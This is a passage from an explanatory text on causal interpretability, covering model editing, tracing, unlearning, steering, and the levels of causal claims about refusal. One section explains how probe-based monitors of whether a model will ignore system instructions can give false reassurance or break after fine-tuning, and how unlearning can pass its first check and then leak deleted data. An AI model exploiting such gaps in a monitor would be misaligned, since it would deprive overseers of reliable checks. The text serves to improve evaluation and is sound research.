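| 60% | 40% | 80% |

If researchers report accuracy separately for ordinary and conflicting prompts, a developer can calculate the expected accuracy for any mix of the two, assuming the conflicts in the product resemble those in the test.

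Another approach is to choose the model that does best in the worst plausible case. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, do this when they learn the map between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. Most earlier methods fit the map to a single environment, meaning one distribution of the variables set from outside. Felekis and colleagues instead minimise the largest error over a range of environments:

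$$\min_{\tau}\ \max_{\rho\,\in\,B_\varepsilon(\hat\rho)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\iota}\big[e(\tau,\rho,\iota)\big]$$

Here *τ* is the map, $\hat\rho$ is the observed environment, $B_\varepsilon(\hat\rho)$ contains every environment within distance *ε* of it, and *e* is the mismatch between the two models after intervention *ι*. They report that their maps held up better than earlier ones when the environment changed, though they did not test language models. In the example above, if conflicts could make up 0 to 60 percent of prompts, the worst case is 40 percent for the "system wins" rule and 80 percent for its rival, so this criterion selects the rival.

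Research on editing facts provides a real example of a misleading mix of test cases. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with every answer token hidden and fill them in over several steps. They adapted a method that changes a fact in the weights, for example so that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of FC Barcelona. The method computed each edit for the state in which the whole answer is hidden. The model always predicts a single-token answer from that state. With a longer answer, the model may already have filled in "Inter" when it predicts "Miami", a state the edit was not designed for.

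Edits worked when the new answer was a single token, but with longer answers, performance fell much more sharply than it did in ordinary language models. This drop would hardly show on the standard test set, CounterFact, because 98 percent of the new answers in it are a single token for LLaDA, one of the models studied. In a second dataset, KAMEL, the figure is 17 percent. Performance recovered substantially when Park and Jo also used partly filled answers to compute the edit.

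### A missing interaction

Suppose a long system prompt contains two sentences that each tell the assistant not to reveal customers' addresses. Suppose also that the assistant withholds the address in 99 percent of attempts if at least one of the sentences is present, and in 20 percent if both are missing. A developer who wants a shorter prompt deletes the first sentence, sees no change and restores it. The developer then deletes the second sentence and again sees no change.

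A causal model without an interaction adds these two effects of zero and predicts that the assistant will still withhold 99 percent of addresses after the developer deletes both sentences. When the developer deletes them, the assistant withholds 20 percent. Such a model can also miss a benefit, because two changes that do nothing separately may help together, as some patches to pairs of layers did.

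The developer can delete every sentence that seemed unnecessary and test the shortened prompt as a whole, instead of testing every combination of sentences. This shows whether the shortened prompt is safe to use, though it doesn't identify which sentences interact.

### Editing a fact where tracing finds it

Researchers once expected causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to show where to edit a fact. For example, a researcher adds random noise to the name "Autonomous University of Madrid" so that the network no longer predicts "Spain" as its location. The researcher then restores the normal activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much the probability of "Spain" recovers. On average, restoring early layers had the largest effect, so the developers of the editing method ROME changed the weights there.

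Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where an edit to a particular fact will work. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited one layer at a time. They measured success with

$$\text{Rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where *p* is the probability of the new, false answer, such as "Sweden". At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with a larger tracing effect had slightly lower scores, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

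The gain of 0.1 points may understate how useful tracing is. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also made a broader, more convincing comparison that included three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points.

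Their explanation is that tracing shows where the network carries a fact during a run, while editing requires knowing where a change will have the desired effect. A strong edit at one layer may override information that other layers add. Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit. It identified the last token of the subject's name, and edits there work better on average.

Some parts of a network look up a fact, and later parts extract it for the answer. Methods that rank parts by their effect on the output tend to select the extraction parts, and editing those can leave the lookup intact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that this makes such edits less robust, and recommends editing the lookup parts instead.

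Researchers now use tracing as a rough guide and then test the edits. Park and Jo found that tracing and editing both pointed to the MLPs in early to middle layers at the subject's last token. The best range for editing overlapped with the one from tracing but did not match it exactly, so they chose each model's layers by measuring how well edits worked.

### Deleting information from known weights

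Nobody knows which weights store a fact in an ordinary network, so when an edit fails, it is hard to tell whether the location was wrong or the editing method was bad. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this in *LACUNA* by choosing the location themselves. They trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on email addresses and other details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only that group's randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights.

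They then tested three methods of unlearning, or removing information from a trained network. AlphaEdit and MemFlex change only the parts of the network thought to hold the information. SimNPO uses gradient descent without first trying to locate it. For comparison, they added an "oracle" that was given the location of the correct weights and could change only those.

Each method's precision score is the probability that a random weight from the correct set showed stronger signs of unlearning than a random weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored highest of the three methods, but only 0.515, while the oracle scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO removed the addresses from the model's answers almost as well as the oracle did, so someone who looked only at the answers would have missed that it had changed mostly the wrong weights.

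The difference appeared after the researchers briefly trained the models on other people's details and tried 200 times to extract the deleted ones. Models edited with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked the email addresses of many of the 100 people whose details should have been removed. The SimNPO model leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. Editing the wrong location can therefore produce a deletion that passes its first test but fails after further training.

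The evidence for precise location has limits. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. The two also used different training objectives, so location was not the only difference between them. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks may not store memories in such well-defined places.

Later work also suggests that finding the right location is not enough for successful unlearning. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that researchers could accurately identify where they had inserted information, but this did not predict which intervention would work better. The best choice of weights depended on the unlearning objective and the kind of personal data. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied only the model. With all three methods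 tested, models that represented the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately lost less of the wanted knowledge. A developer who has found the right weights still has to test the edit on related facts and after further training.

### Steering at random heads

Researchers often treat successful steering as evidence that they have found where a network represents something. Wang and Veitch (2025) show how this inference can go wrong in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They repeated an experiment on Alpaca 7B that used probes to find 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction at these heads made the answers more truthful while keeping them informative. This worked much better than the same procedure at 16 randomly chosen heads, and the difference was highly significant over 16 random selections.

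Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple directions with edits trained on pairs of true and false answers. At the 16 heads found by probes, the trained edits worked about as well as fine-tuning without restriction on heads. But trained edits at random heads were often as good. They also trained edits at 24 random heads, one head at a time. Edits at five of these heads matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy.

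A trained edit can produce the behaviour itself, much as a flexible alignment map can produce the right answers in an interchange test. A successful edit at an attention head therefore doesn't show that the network represents truthfulness there. The choice of head still matters for control, since edits at 19 of the 24 heads worked less well, but probe accuracy did not identify the heads where edits worked best.

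The experiment also tested fine-tuning, a simpler alternative to steering, and it gave a far better balance of truthful and informative answers than the original steering method. On LLaDA, however, Park and Jo's edit at a chosen location carried over to reworded questions substantially better than constrained fine-tuning did. The two studies differ in model, task and method, so they do not support a general preference for either approach.

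Rewriting the prompt takes fewer resources than either method. Forceful wording and steering each raised compliance in the system–user conflicts, but on different models and prompts, so we can't tell from those results which is better. A fair comparison would use the same model and prompts, give each method the same data for tuning, and count damaged answers as failures.

### A monitor that reads a by-product

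A developer might train a probe to warn when the network is about to ignore a system instruction. The warnings can be useful even if the probe reads a feature that doesn't influence the decision, like the unused number in the steering example, as long as the feature stays correlated with the decision. But steering along such a probe's direction won't change the answers, and if the developer checks the result with the same probe, the fix will appear to have worked.

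Fine-tuning can also break a monitor. Wang and Veitch point out that changes at unrelated locations can alter the network's behaviour, so monitoring the heads a probe selected is unreliable. After any change to the weights, the developer needs to recheck the monitor's warnings against actual answers.

The mix of prompts also affects what share of a monitor's warnings are correct. Suppose a probe is right 97 percent of the time, both when the network ignores the instruction and when it follows it. On a balanced test set, 97 percent of its warnings are correct. In a product where the network ignores the instruction in 2 percent of conversations, 10,000 conversations contain 200 failures, and the probe catches 194 of them. It also gives 294 false warnings in the other 9,800 conversations, so only 40 percent of its warnings are correct.

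### Three levels of causal claim

Many of these mistakes begin when someone treats one kind of evidence as another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), uses Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to separate three kinds of claim. Its main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

| Level | Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
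|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | An activation predicts whether the model refuses | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Interventional | Replacing the activation changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, and it will work against new attacks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a certain change would have led to refusal | The change would have worked in this run | The same change will work on other prompts |

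Their argument is that evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Evidence at the right level can also fit several explanations, so a researcher should say which ones it cannot tell apart. They give three main examples:

- Patching a set of components changes a behaviour, and researchers call the set "the mechanism". The experiment shows that these components can change the behaviour, but other components might do so as well.
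- A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations accurately from features that are easy to describe, and researchers conclude that they have found the network's concepts. Many other sets of features could rebuild the activations equally well.
- A steering vector makes answers more polite, and researchers conclude that the network has a politeness variable. The vector might combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the network doesn't normally use.

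A researcher can test a counterfactual claim about a particular activation by rerunning the same prompt with that activation changed. We therefore think Joshi and colleagues are too pessimistic about such claims when they describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Claims about what would have happened if the network "had not intended to refuse" are much harder to establish, because the researcher first has to show which activations represent that intention.

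Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often papers overstate their evidence. A language model, with human oversight, classified the level of each method and the level implied by the wording of each claim. The wording implied a higher level than the method's in 53.5 percent of the claims that could be scored, usually by one level. The figure fell to 47.0 percent when they did not count cases that depended only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". When the same model repeated the classification with a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9 percent.

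These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers interpret a few words. Their codebook classifies "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist in the same paper classifies it as an associational one. A paper that concludes from a probe that a network "encodes" a property therefore overclaims by two levels under the codebook but makes no error under the checklist. Agreement among seven language models on the level of each claim's wording was also only moderate. The study is good evidence that loose wording is common, but Joshi and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of how many findings are wrong.

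### When an imperfect model is good enough

Some researchers reply that a causal model doesn't have to be correct to be useful. On this pragmatic view, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and colleagues, researchers should pick a measurable task that stands in for their real goal and judge methods by their performance on it. The history of model editing supports this view. ROME rewrote facts with an average score of 99 percent at layer 6, even though tracing often indicated that those facts were stored elsewhere. Researchers who required a correct account of storage first would have rejected this effective method.

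Joshi and colleagues answer that success on the substitute task matters only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there but fail on the real goal. They cite edits that fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. Similarly, edits that did well on CounterFact failed on long answers in Park and Jo's experiments.

We think the pragmatic view is right about many uses. A developer who only wants to change the network's behaviour is making an interventional claim, and can ignore whether the causal model describes the true mechanism. But the developer still has to meet a demanding standard, which is to test the intervention on the prompts where it will be used, including rare ones and ones where a failure would do serious harm. An explanation becomes more valuable when nobody can collect those prompts in advance, as with new attacks on a network's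 safeguards. The developer then has to rely on an explanation of why the intervention works, and if that explanation is wrong, the intervention may fail without warning.

### What to report

In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state what they measured, the level of their evidence and of their claim, the alternatives they could not rule out, the robustness checks they ran and the cases to which the claim applies. For a test of how a network uses instructions, this means describing the variables, inputs, interventions and alternatives precisely enough for someone else to repeat the test. The table gives an example for the letter task, with invented results.

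| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Variables and rule | The operation is "first" or "last", and the answer is the letter of the word that the operation names |
| Location and map | Eight dimensions at the last instruction token in layer 12, found with a rotation; chosen from 32 layers using separate prompts |
| Inputs covered | English words of 4 to 10 letters, six phrasings, instruction before the word; the 6 percent of prompts that the network answered wrongly are excluded |
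| Interventions | 2,000 swaps of the operation between prompts with different words, half of which should change the answer |
| Results | 91 percent success when the answer should change and 97 percent when it should not; on new phrasings, 62 and 96 percent |
| Rivals excluded | The activation holds the finished letter (impossible, because the word comes later); the map creates the effect (on a random network, 5 percent of answers changed as predicted) |
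| Rivals remaining | The network may keep another copy of the operation elsewhere |
| Claim | For these six phrasings, swapping this part of the activation usually changes which letter the network gives |
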